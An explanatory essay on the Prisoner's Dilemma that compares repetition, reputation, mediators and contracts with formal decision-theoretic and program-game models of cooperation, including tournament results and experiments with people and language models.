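# What formal decision-theoretic models of cooperation add beyond simpler practical approaches

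## What is being compared, and what would count as an advantage?

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get the credit for discovering it around 1950. It is now the standard model of situations in which self-interest works against a shared gain, such as two firms setting prices or two rival states deciding how much to spend on arms.

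Many researchers have looked for a way out of the dilemma by changing the circumstances of the game, such as by repeating it, making the players' records public, or letting the players sign contracts. Others keep the single meeting and change the players instead, using formal theories of rational choice or computer programs that can read each other's code. This second approach draws on conditional probability and mathematical logic, and it takes some effort to follow. Whether it is worth the effort depends on what it achieves that repetition or a contract could not.

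### The game

A story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the structure without any prisoners. Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hand over a cap (cooperate) or keep it (defect). Suppose each values their own cap at 1, the other's cap at 2, and the pair at 3. Rose's payoff comes first in each cell:

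| | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Rose defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to get AI agents to cooperate, uses these payoffs. Other papers use different numbers, but whether a game is a Prisoner's Dilemma depends only on how the payoffs rank. The payoffs must include everything the players care about. If Rose would feel bad about keeping her cap, her payoffs change, and she may not be in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

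If Bill hands over his cap, Rose gets 3 by keeping hers and 2 by handing it over. If Bill keeps his, she gets 1 by keeping hers and 0 by handing it over. Keeping the cap (defecting) therefore strictly dominates cooperating, which means that it gives a higher payoff against every possible action of the other player. Rose can work this out without guessing how Bill thinks or even knowing his payoffs. Bill is in the same position, so both defect and both get 1.

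Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Rose would go from 2 to 3 by switching from mutual cooperation, but from 1 to 0 by switching from mutual defection. The fact that an outcome is an equilibrium doesn't show that it is good. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off, and an outcome is efficient if no Pareto improvement is possible. Three of the four outcomes in the table are efficient, including the two lopsided ones, but mutual defection is not.

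All this concerns a one-shot game, played once, with no later rounds in which to reward or punish. Repetition can change the calculation, but it matters how the game ends. Suppose Rose and Bill know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth there is no future left to protect, so both defect. Nothing they do in the ninth can then affect the tenth, so both defect there too, and the argument runs back to the first round. (People do not behave like this. In long games of known length they play much as they do when the length is open, except in the last few rounds.)

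If the game instead continues after each round with some fixed probability, there is no last round for the argument to start from. Defecting now gains Rose 1. If Bill responds by defecting in every later round, she loses 1 in each of them, so cooperating is at least as good for her as long as she expects at least one more round on average. Repetition therefore adds a better equilibrium, but permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium too.

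### Two camps

The practical approaches leave players self-interested and change the consequences of their actions. A cooperation mechanism is a change to the setting of a game that lets such players cooperate in equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues study four: repeated play with one partner, play with changing partners whose records are visible, a mediator that acts for any player who delegates to it, and contracts that attach payments to actions. They require that a mechanism leave players free to act as they would have in the original game and add no payoff from outside, so a sponsor who pays people to cooperate does not count. Rules of thumb such as tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move) are also practical approaches, because anyone can follow them without a view about what rational choice is.

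The formal models concern links between the two players' choices that do not depend on later rewards or penalties. One possible link is resemblance. If Bill is an exact replica of Rose, the two will do the same thing, so they will get either 2 each or 1 each. Whether that gives Rose a reason to cooperate depends on one's decision theory, meaning one's account of what makes a choice rational. Under causal decision theory, she should defect, since her act has no effect on Bill's. Under evidential decision theory, she should cooperate, since her cooperating would be good evidence that he does too. Under functional decision theory, she should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever it runs. Another possible link is readable code. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other's source code and then picks an action, so one program's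 cooperation can depend on what the other program would do.

There is no sharp line between the formal models and the simpler approaches. Repeated games have a large body of theorems, theorists analyse program games with ordinary Nash equilibrium, and Tewolde and colleagues name open-source play as another candidate mechanism for future tests. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) instead arranges the approaches on a rough scale, from traditional ones that make sense for humans to novel ones that seem far-fetched for humans but may suit software. A scale is probably more accurate than a two-way division, and the question of what the more elaborate models add arises anywhere along it.

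### What a formal model could add

Five things could count as an advantage of a formal model: a cooperative outcome where the simpler approach has none, a guarantee, an explanation, a usable design, and a warning of failure.

The most striking advantage would be a new outcome. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds, each with a final $10,000 to give away. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning up its own town at 3. In units of $10,000, the payoffs are 5, 4, 3 and 2, which is the cap game with 2 added to every number. Acting independently, each fund cleans up its own town. Repetition cannot help because neither fund has any more money to give. But if AI systems with public source code manage the funds, each can make its climate donation depend on the other's code. However, two funds willing to publish their code might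 also be willing to sign a contract that makes each gift conditional on the other. A formal model should be fully credited with an outcome only where simpler remedies are unavailable, and the one-shot setting alone rules out only some of them.

Guarantees are easier to find. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. A program that always defects is also unexploitable, so the guarantee is useful only if the program can cooperate too. Barasz and colleagues construct unexploitable programs that cooperate with programs written differently from themselves. Tit-for-tat lacks this guarantee because it cooperates in the first round, where it gets 0 against an opponent that always defects.

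An explanation could be valuable even if nobody ever built anything from it. *The End of Decision Theory*, a philosophical essay, defends the view that decision theorists aim to describe how an idealised decider decides, rather than to give advice, and that the idealisation is useful because it helps explain real behaviour. But a model can fit behaviour without explaining it. Real twins cooperate with each other in Prisoner's Dilemmas more often than strangers do, as the replica argument might lead one to expect. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nothing suggests that twins cooperate because of that argument.

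Researchers who work on formal models acknowledge that usable designs are hard to produce. Conitzer and Oesterheld complain that the philosophical literature gives little guidance on how to build an agent that, for instance, cooperates with a copy of itself. Barasz and colleagues say explicitly that their theorems show a more advanced decision theory is possible, not that it is practical. Their setup assumes that agents can exchange source code with perfect reliability and carry out computations that may be intractably long. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that if the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be impossible. They prefer programs that run the opponent and respond to what it does, partly because such programs are easy to write.

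The remaining kind of advantage is a warning of possible failure. Consider one program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects, and another that defects unless it can prove that its opponent cooperates. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Dennis and Russell prove that copies of the second program reach mutual cooperation more easily. Many readers expect the opposite, so a designer who relied on intuition would pick the wrong program. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) concerns a different failure, which arises when players want different agreements. Each player's strategy may be part of some efficient equilibrium, but if the players are aiming for different equilibria, their strategies together do not form one.

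Ordinary game theory can also produce alarming results, so a warning counts in favour of the formal models only if ordinary game theory would have missed it. In an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7. The lower of the two levels sets the quality of the whole service. Each agent's payoff is that quality plus a bonus, which is 4 for the agent that picked the lower level, or 2 each if they tie. If both pick 7, each gets 9. But either could drop to 6 and get 10, the other would then do better by going lower still, and the only equilibrium has both at level 0 with a payoff of 2. Ordinary game theory predicts this outcome without a theory of self-reading programs.

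### Yardsticks

Theorists judge a proposed strategy by whether it is in equilibrium, whether the outcome is efficient, whether an opponent can exploit it, whether cooperation survives harmless differences in how the programs are written (robustness), and how much computing it needs. A strategy can do very well on most of these criteria and still be nearly useless. CliqueBot, the program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, is in equilibrium with its copy, and the two earn the efficient payoff of 2 each. It also cannot be exploited and takes almost no computing to run. But if the other program's text differs in even one harmless way, both programs defect.

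Practitioners measure how strategies perform against each other, using tournament scores, how often players cooperate, and whether a strategy survives selection. The usual model of selection is the replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. If a strategy makes up a share *p* of the population and scores *V*ᵢ where the average score is *V*, its share in the next generation is *p* × *V*ᵢ / *V*. If half the population in the one-shot cap game always cooperates and half always defects, cooperators average 1 and defectors average 2. The population average is 1.5, so the cooperators' share falls from a half to a third in the next generation. It then falls to a sixth, and then to below 5%.

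Tewolde and colleagues also report the share of the possible gain that players achieve, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. In the cap game, each act of cooperation adds exactly 1 to the joint total, so a whole population's share equals its cooperation rate. An individual's share can differ from their cooperation rate, because a player who defects on a cooperator gets a payoff of 3, which is 2 on the scale. In the experiments with contracts, Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash, run without step-by-step reasoning, averaged 1.14 across four games, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated.

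These practical measures can give conflicting results. In a 2004 tournament of the repeated game, a team from the University of Southampton won after submitting more than half of the 223 strategies. Most of its entries were designed to recognise the team's favourite by a coded series of opening moves, let the favourite exploit them, and defect against all other strategies. Under selection, those helpers would soon die out, and the favourite would have to face its strongest competitors without their help.

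Neither camp has a strategy that is best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues give a short proof for programs. For any program, there could be an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one.

A model can pass the theorists' tests and fail the practitioners' because proving that a cooperative equilibrium exists doesn't show that players will reach it. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and a reputation system with sufficiently deep records can all sustain cooperation in equilibrium, provided that further rounds are likely enough in the settings that depend on them. When they tested language models in these settings, the models achieved 80% of the possible gain under contracts and 23% under that reputation system. Learning algorithms have a similar problem. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that standard ones end in mutual defection in both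 repeated games and program games. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues report that learners who keep switching to the best response fail to find the cooperative equilibria. This is probably because cooperating benefits a learner only when its opponent already makes cooperation conditional. Against any other opponent, defecting raises the learner's payoff by 1 every time, and the learner discovers this first.

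Conversely, tit-for-tat came first in both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, but two tit-for-tat players are generally not in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the stricter kind in which each strategy remains a best reply after any history of play. If one of them defected once, the other would do better to overlook it than to retaliate as the rule requires. The tournament entries executed their moves without error, so this weakness never hurt tit-for-tat's results against its own copy.

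## How far do repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts go?

In the repeated cap game, the threat of permanent defection is enough to keep Rose cooperating if she expects at least one more round on average. The strategy behind this threat, called grim trigger, is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect in every later round. If δ is the probability that each round is followed by another, the expected number of further rounds is δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 1 when δ ≥ 1/2. In general, the threshold for δ is the gain from defecting on a cooperator instead of cooperating, divided by the difference between the payoff for defecting on a cooperator and the payoff for mutual defection. In the cap game that is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. No available punishment is harsher than permanent defection, so if δ is below the threshold, no other strategy can sustain mutual cooperation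 either.

Tit-for-tat has the same threshold in the cap game. If Rose defects once against it, she gains 1. To restore cooperation, she must then cooperate while Bill retaliates, so if there is a next round, she gets 0 in it instead of 2. Her expected loss is 2δ, which is at least 1 when δ is at least 1/2.

The theory of repeated games shows that players can sustain mutual cooperation, but it doesn't predict that they will, because repetition can support many other outcomes too. By the folk theorem, players who are likely enough to meet again can sustain, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, nearly any average payoffs that the game can produce and that give each player more than the others could hold them to, which is 1 in the cap game. For example, Rose could defect in two rounds out of every five while Bill always cooperates. She would average 2.4 and he would average 1.2. Bill would accept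 this if the alternative were permanent mutual defection, which gives him only 1. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) quote the economist Jean Tirole's phrase "an embarrassment of riches" for this abundance of equilibria.

### When partners change

Rose can have a reason to cooperate with Bill even if they never meet again, provided her next partner can find out how she treated him. This is indirect reciprocity, and it depends on what the records contain. With first-order reputation, players see only what their partner did in earlier rounds. If everyone cooperates with partners whose records are clean and defects on the rest, Rose has a reason to cooperate with a stranger, because later partners would defect on her if she didn't.

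Rose runs into trouble when she meets Carl, who has defected in the past. She is supposed to defect on him, but doing so puts a defection on her own record. Her next partner cannot tell whether she was punishing Carl or exploiting him, so he defects on her. If Rose expects many more rounds, she may prefer to cooperate with Carl to keep her record clean. But if everyone does this, Carl goes unpunished. Tewolde and colleagues describe players as second-order free riders when they avoid punishing defectors because it would hurt them.

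Higher-order reputation adds the records of past partners, and of those partners' partners, so Rose's next partner can see that Carl's record justified how she treated him. However, this partner has a much longer history to read and interpret, and Tewolde and colleagues cite evidence that first-order rules describe human behaviour better.

### Mediators and contracts

The players know a mediator's full plan before they decide whether to delegate to it. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Rose and Bill now have three options each:

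| | Bill delegates | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rose delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Rose cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Rose defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bill delegates, Rose gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If he does anything else, delegating and defecting give her the same payoff. So she never does worse by delegating than by defecting, and she always does better by delegating than by cooperating on her own. The game doesn't need a second round, and the mediator doesn't need the power to fine anyone, since its only response to a player who stays out is to defect. However, if Bill defects, Rose gains nothing by delegating, so mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium.

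A navigation app may be an everyday example of a mediator, since it coordinates the routes of drivers who follow its directions. A mediator's published plan also resembles a program that both players can read, and program games have their own folk theorem.

Contracts change the payoffs directly. Suppose Rose and Bill sign a contract under which a player who defects on a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2:

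| | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Rose defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Under the contract, each player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Cooperation is therefore the dominant action, as it would be with any payment above 1. If Bill defects, Rose still gets 2 by cooperating under the contract, whereas her best self-interested choice under the mediator leaves her with 1.

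Contracts can also divide the gains in ways that were impossible in the original game. Rose and Bill could add a clause under which Bill pays Rose 0.5 if both cooperate, giving her 2.5 and him 1.5. No mixture of the four original outcomes gives those averages. But Tewolde and colleagues note that some kinds of contract rule out inefficient outcomes while allowing very unequal ones.

The players still have to sign. If Bill refuses, Rose's signature has no effect, so in one equilibrium both refuse and then defect. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that letting each player separately make binding promises of payment does not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Later designs therefore require both parties to accept a contract before it takes effect, or have them commit to payments in small steps.

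### One theorem for all four

The theorem of Tewolde and colleagues about these mechanisms applies to any game with finitely many players and actions, not only the Prisoner's Dilemma. If such a game has a combination of actions that every player strictly prefers to one of its Nash equilibria, then under mediation or contracts the players can get that combination's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The same is true under repetition and higher-order reputation if the probability of another round is high enough. The preferred combination need not be an equilibrium of the original game.

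The proof generalises grim trigger. Everyone plays the preferred combination, and if anyone deviates, everyone returns to the old equilibrium. For mediators and contracts, the proof must also cover an earlier stage in which players propose terms and vote on them. The result is weaker with first-order reputation, where the theorem guarantees a Nash equilibrium with the preferred payoffs but not a subgame-perfect one. The same is true when players see only a limited number of past rounds, provided that number is large enough.

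This is a strong baseline for the formal models to beat, because the theorem is general and the strategies are simple. However, under all four mechanisms, it is still a subgame-perfect equilibrium for everyone to defect unconditionally and reject any contract.

### Tournaments

Axelrod ran two tournaments in which submitted programs played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. (The threshold for grim trigger is again 1/2.) Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and one that chose at random. The first tournament drew 14 entries and the second 63. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, won both. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it never defected first, retaliated promptly, forgave, didn't try to outdo its opponent, and was simple enough to understand.

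The code for Axelrod's first tournament is lost, but the programs from the second survive. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports 25,000 reruns of the tournament with the restored programs. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so with different random draws Axelrod might well have announced another winner. Borufsen's program mostly plays tit-for-tat, but it tries to escape from cycles of retaliation, and every 25 moves it checks whether its opponent seems to be playing at random or defecting heavily.

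The field also suited tit-for-tat. Entrants in the second tournament knew the result of the first, and many wrote programs that would cooperate with its winner. On average, programs cooperated 75% of the time. When Knight and colleagues added up to four newer strategies to the original field, tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of the enlarged tournaments. But when they ran a tournament with 272 strategies, the best of the original entries, Borufsen's program, came 16th.

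A single mistake can disrupt cooperation between tit-for-tat players. Suppose two of them are cooperating in the cap game and Rose defects by mistake. Bill retaliates in the next round, while Rose goes back to cooperating. Rose then retaliates in turn, and they alternate defections, averaging 1.5 each instead of 2, until another mistake changes the pattern. When Knight and colleagues gave each move in Axelrod's second tournament a 1% chance of flipping, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat finished below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. This test is a little unfair to the entrants, who might have made their programs more forgiving if they had expected errors. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed data from the first tournament in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* and likewise found that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the definition of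 success, and the payoffs.

Repetition can also reward a player who has no interest in fairness. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies that force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the opponent does. They named these zero-determinant strategies because each one sets a determinant in the algebra to zero. In an example their formulas give for the cap game, Rose cooperates with probability 5/7 if Bill cooperated in the last round, and defects if he defected.

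In the long run, Rose therefore cooperates 5/7 as often as Bill. If he cooperates in every round, she averages 16/7 (about 2.29) and he averages 10/7 (about 1.43). Compared with the 1 that each gets from mutual defection, she gains 9/7 and he gains 3/7, a third as much. If he cooperates less often, both gains shrink in proportion. Bill's best reply is therefore to cooperate all the time and accept the smaller share. His only other option is to refuse and hope that Rose relents, which fails if she has fixed her strategy and stopped paying attention.

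Press and Dyson also proved that a longer memory gives Bill no advantage against an opponent who remembers only the last round.

Neither result carries over well to a tournament. Two players who both use Rose's strategy will cooperate less and less until they are stuck in mutual defection. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, ran 176 strategies against each other in 50,000 repetitions of a tournament. One extortionate strategy typically outscored 151 of its 175 opponents head to head, and the program that always defects outscored 162. Yet none of the 15 strategies with the most head-to-head wins was among the 15 with the highest scores. Tit-for-tat never outscores an opponent in a match, because it never defects first, and it won none of the 50,000 tournaments.

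Strategies that Harper and colleagues had trained with learning algorithms took the top 11 places. The best was a lookup table that chose each move based on the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. Memory probably helps in a tournament because it lets a program work out what sort of opponent it faces, a problem that doesn't arise in Press and Dyson's proof. The trained strategies never defected first against the other strong programs, but they exploited weak ones. They also had an advantage over the older entries because they had been trained against many of the opponents they then met.

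Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran about 45,600 tournaments with random line-ups drawn from 195 strategies, so that their results would depend less on any one line-up. Some tournaments had errors, some had random endings, and some had both. No strategy did well in every type of tournament. Winners tended to cooperate about as often as the average program in their tournament, except where there were both errors and random endings. They keep Axelrod's advice to reciprocate, and to avoid defecting first when matches are long or free of errors. Contrary to his warnings against envy and cleverness, they conclude that it pays to be a little envious and that it is fine to be clever. They also advise adapting a strategy to the other entrants.

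An equilibrium threshold can be far from practical advice. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation as long as the chance of the match ending after each round is no more than 50%. But an earlier analysis of this project's data, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), found that strategies that mostly defect were already dominant once that chance reached about 10%. The threshold assumes an opponent who will reward cooperation and punish defection. Many programs in a mixed field do neither, and a short match leaves little time to find out which ones they are.

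### How people play

Dal Bó and Fréchette compiled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices in Prisoner's Dilemmas, most of them repeated games with a known chance of another round (δ). Each participant played a series of games with different partners. In the first game, 34% of people cooperated in the opening round when δ was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium, compared with 51% when it was high enough. By the seventh game, the figures were 14% and 49%, so people had learned to defect where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, but about half still defected where it could be.

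One likely reason is that the threshold of 1/2 assumes that Rose is certain Bill is playing grim trigger. If she thinks he might always defect, she must consider the risk of getting 0 in the first round. Suppose she gives probability *p* to grim trigger and 1 − *p* to constant defection. In the cap game, grim trigger is at least as good for her as always defecting if *p* ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. When δ is 1/2, she has to be certain. When δ is 2/3, even odds are enough, and economists then call cooperation risk dominant. When δ is 0.9, a one-in-nine chance that Bill is playing grim trigger is enough.

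This refinement fits the data better. In the opening round of the seventh game, 16% of people cooperated where cooperation was not risk dominant, compared with 56% where it was. The latter figure rose to 63% by the fifteenth game. When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games. They cooperated at high rates only when it was worthwhile even for players who had serious doubts about their partners. People also learned from experience, and were 12 percentage points more likely to open by cooperating if their previous partner had done so.

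Most participants used one of three simple strategies (tit-for-tat, grim trigger or constant defection) in 15 of the 17 experimental conditions for which Dal Bó and Fréchette report estimates. One small experiment, with 22 participants, had payoffs in the same proportions as the cap game and a 3/4 chance of another round. An estimated 40% of participants played tit-for-tat, 21% played grim trigger, and 30% always defected. The remaining 9% defected first and then copied their partner. When researchers made it harder to see what a partner had done, people became more forgiving or waited for a second or third bad signal before retaliating, which is a sensible response to the problem that errors cause for tit-for-tat.

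### What each approach requires

Repetition requires a high enough chance of meeting the same partner again. The players also need to know roughly what happened in earlier rounds, though it is unclear how accurately. In an experiment with only 16 participants, the researchers sometimes replaced both players' payoffs with the amount a cooperator gets from a defector. Participants cooperated 68% of the time if they learned afterwards which payoffs were false, and 21% if they did not. A later experiment gave each player a private signal of the other's move that was wrong 10% of the time. In the later games, people cooperated in the first round 61% of the time, compared with 65% when they saw the actual moves.

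Reputation removes the need to meet the same partner again, but somebody has to keep records and make them available to future partners. The records must also follow the player, since otherwise a player could escape a bad record by taking a new name after each defection. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) argues that how much cooperation a large population can support depends on who meets whom, what people know about each other, and which rewards and punishments are feasible.

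A mediator works in a single meeting, but both players must trust it to follow its plan, and it must be able to see which players have delegated to it and act for them. A contract also works in a single meeting if somebody can observe the actions and enforce the payment. The payment must be in something that both sides value. If Rose's caps have sentimental value to her, giving one to Bill as compensation may hurt her far more than it helps him.

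Any one of these is enough to make cooperation an equilibrium. But two strangers who meet once, with no records, no mediator they both trust and nobody to enforce an agreement, have none of them, so they still face the original cap game.

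## Does the choice of decision theory change the answer in a one-shot dilemma?

Suppose Rose learns that Bill, the stranger she is about to meet, reasons exactly as she does. She still has no cooperation mechanism to rely on, but she now knows something about what he will do. The game is symmetric and both players have the same information, so if only one choice is rational, both will make it. According to this argument, the rational choice must be to cooperate, since 2 each is better than 1 each.

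Anatol Rapoport gave this argument in *Two-Person Game Theory* (1966). Douglas Hofstadter popularised it in a 1983 *Scientific American* column and called the reasoning superrational. A superrational player assumes that the others are superrational too, and picks the action that would be best if everyone picked it. That is a strong assumption to make about strangers. Two intelligent, well-informed people can still disagree about what to do, so Rose needs a specific reason to think that Bill's choice will match hers.

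### The link to Newcomb's problem

Philosophers were already arguing about a similar puzzle, Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player can take both a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1 million or nothing, or take only the opaque box. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the opaque box only if the prediction was that the player would take that box alone. People who take only the opaque box usually leave with $1 million, and people who take both usually leave with $1,000. Yet whatever the opaque box contains, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking it alone.

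The political scientist Steven Brams connected this puzzle with the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1975, and the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that a Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. In the cap game, Rose's own cap is like the transparent box, since keeping it guarantees her its value of 1. Bill's cap, worth 2 to her, is like the opaque box, since she gets it only if Bill hands it over, which she can't affect. If Bill is enough like her, his choice matches hers as reliably as a good prediction would. Handing over her cap is then like taking only the opaque box, and keeping it is like taking both.

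### Three theories and an exact copy

Under each of the three main decision theories, Rose works out an average payoff for each act and chooses the act with the higher one. The theories differ in what probability she should assign to Bill cooperating.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Her choice can't affect Bill's, so she uses the same probability *q* that he will cooperate whichever act she is considering. Cooperating gives her 2*q* on average, while defecting gives her 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, which is always 1 more. Bill being a copy doesn't change this. He reasons the same way, so they both defect and each get 1.

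Under evidential decision theory (EDT), Rose should choose the act with the highest expected payoff, conditional on her choosing it. She therefore uses one probability that Bill cooperates if she cooperates, and another if she defects. If Bill is her exact copy, these are 1 and 0, so cooperating gives her 2 and defecting gives her 1. She doesn't have to believe that she is influencing Bill. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defends this kind of reasoning for AI agents built from the same underlying model. An agent that predicts its own actions along with everything else can use what it learns about itself to predict others like it.

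Under functional decision theory (FDT), Rose chooses the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares the players to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly, they will both display 7336 when given 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Rose and her copy run the same procedure, so they will also give the same output. FDT therefore tells Rose to cooperate, because she gets 2 if both cooperate and only 1 if both defect.

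EDT and FDT agree about the copy, but they disagree when an action and an outcome are correlated for some other reason. In the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Brian Skyrms, a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, but smoking does not cause cancer. On the usual reading of EDT, someone who would enjoy smoking should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion. Under CDT and FDT, they should smoke, since abstaining doesn't remove the lesion and the lesion isn't running anyone's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a single rule under which a person would smoke in this case and take one box in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor uses a model of how the player decides.

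### How good does the match have to be?

Exact copies are rare, so it matters how quickly the case for cooperation weakens as the players become less alike. Suppose Bill matches Rose's choice with probability *p*, whichever choice she makes. If she cooperates, she gets 2 when he matches her and 0 when he doesn't, an average of 2*p*. If she defects, she gets 1 when he matches her and 3 when he doesn't, an average of *p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − 2*p*. Under EDT she should cooperate if 2*p* ≥ 3 − 2*p*, which means *p* ≥ 3/4. For example, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2 when *p* is 90%, but cooperating is worth only 1.2 and defecting 1.8 when *p* is 60%.

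The threshold depends on the payoffs. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the twin dilemma, mutual cooperation pays $1 million each, mutual defection pays $1,000 each, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets $1,001,000 while the cooperator gets nothing. The threshold match probability is only 50.05%, because defecting gains a player just $1,000, while the other player's cooperation is worth $1 million.

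Under EDT, Rose should cooperate only if her choice is evidence about Bill's, and a high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee that. If 90% of people cooperate and they choose independently, two strangers will make the same choice 82% of the time. That is above 3/4, but Rose should still defect because Bill is 90% likely to cooperate whatever she does. For her to cooperate in the cap game, the probability that Bill cooperates must be at least 50 percentage points higher if she cooperates than if she defects.

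Under FDT, it matters why Bill's choice matches Rose's, as well as how often. Suppose there is a probability *r* that Bill is running Rose's own decision procedure, and that otherwise he chooses independently. If the procedure outputs "cooperate" rather than "defect", Bill's chance of cooperating rises by *r*. This adds 2*r* to Rose's expected payoff, while her own cooperation subtracts 1, so she should cooperate if *r* is at least 1/2. If Bill tosses a coin whenever he isn't running her procedure, an *r* of 1/2 gives an overall match rate of 3/4, the same as the threshold under EDT.

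Suppose instead that Rose and Bill are siblings who match 90% of the time only because they either both have or both lack a hidden gene that makes people cooperative. This has the same structure as the smoking lesion problem. Under the usual version of EDT, Rose should cooperate, because cooperating would be evidence that they both have the gene. Under FDT, she should defect, because Bill's choice doesn't depend on the output of her decision procedure. Some evidential theorists also think she should defect. They argue that if Rose can already feel the inclination the gene produces, her act gives her no further evidence about Bill. But Yudkowsky and Soares note that a version of EDT with this "tickle defence" also leads people to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

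### The case for defecting on a copy

The dominance argument, that Rose does better by keeping her cap whatever Bill has done, is still the main objection to cooperating. A friend who could see Bill's choice and cared only about Rose's payoff would always tell her to keep the cap.

The economist Ken Binmore calls the symmetry argument "the fallacy of the twins". He accepts that two rational players in the same position will do the same thing, but says this doesn't let either of them choose what both will do. If defecting is rational, both will defect, which is just as symmetric as both cooperating. In his short introduction *Game Theory* (2007), Binmore adds that the argument would work for identical twins whose genes fixed their behaviour, if the question was which behaviour would serve those genes best, but that this would be a one-player game rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma.

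Binmore's objection works well against Rapoport, who infers that the players are alike from their rationality alone. It is weaker against FDT. FDT's defenders would largely accept Binmore's description of the copy case as one procedure choosing for two bodies, but they would deny that this makes the case irrelevant. Two computers can run the same program and each face the payoffs in the cap table.

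Defenders of cooperation also point out that cooperating copies end up richer. The standard reply is that some situations reward irrationality. For example, a predictor could reward people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what a player decides, not to how they decide it, so anyone can earn the million by predictably taking one box.

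The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed a paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He thinks a selfish person should defect on her own clone. He grants that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. But he would compare how people do once they are in a given situation, however they got there, and by that standard defecting does better. He admits he can't prove that his test is the right one. Each side uses a measure of success that favours its own theory.

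Schwarz also proposes a simpler way to get cooperation, by building agents that follow CDT and care about others. If Rose values Bill's payoff as much as her own, cooperating is worth 4 to her when he cooperates and 3 when he defects, while defecting is worth 3 and 2 respectively, so cooperating is dominant. She needs to give his payoff only a little more than half the weight of her own, because cooperating lowers her payoff by 1 and raises his by 2.

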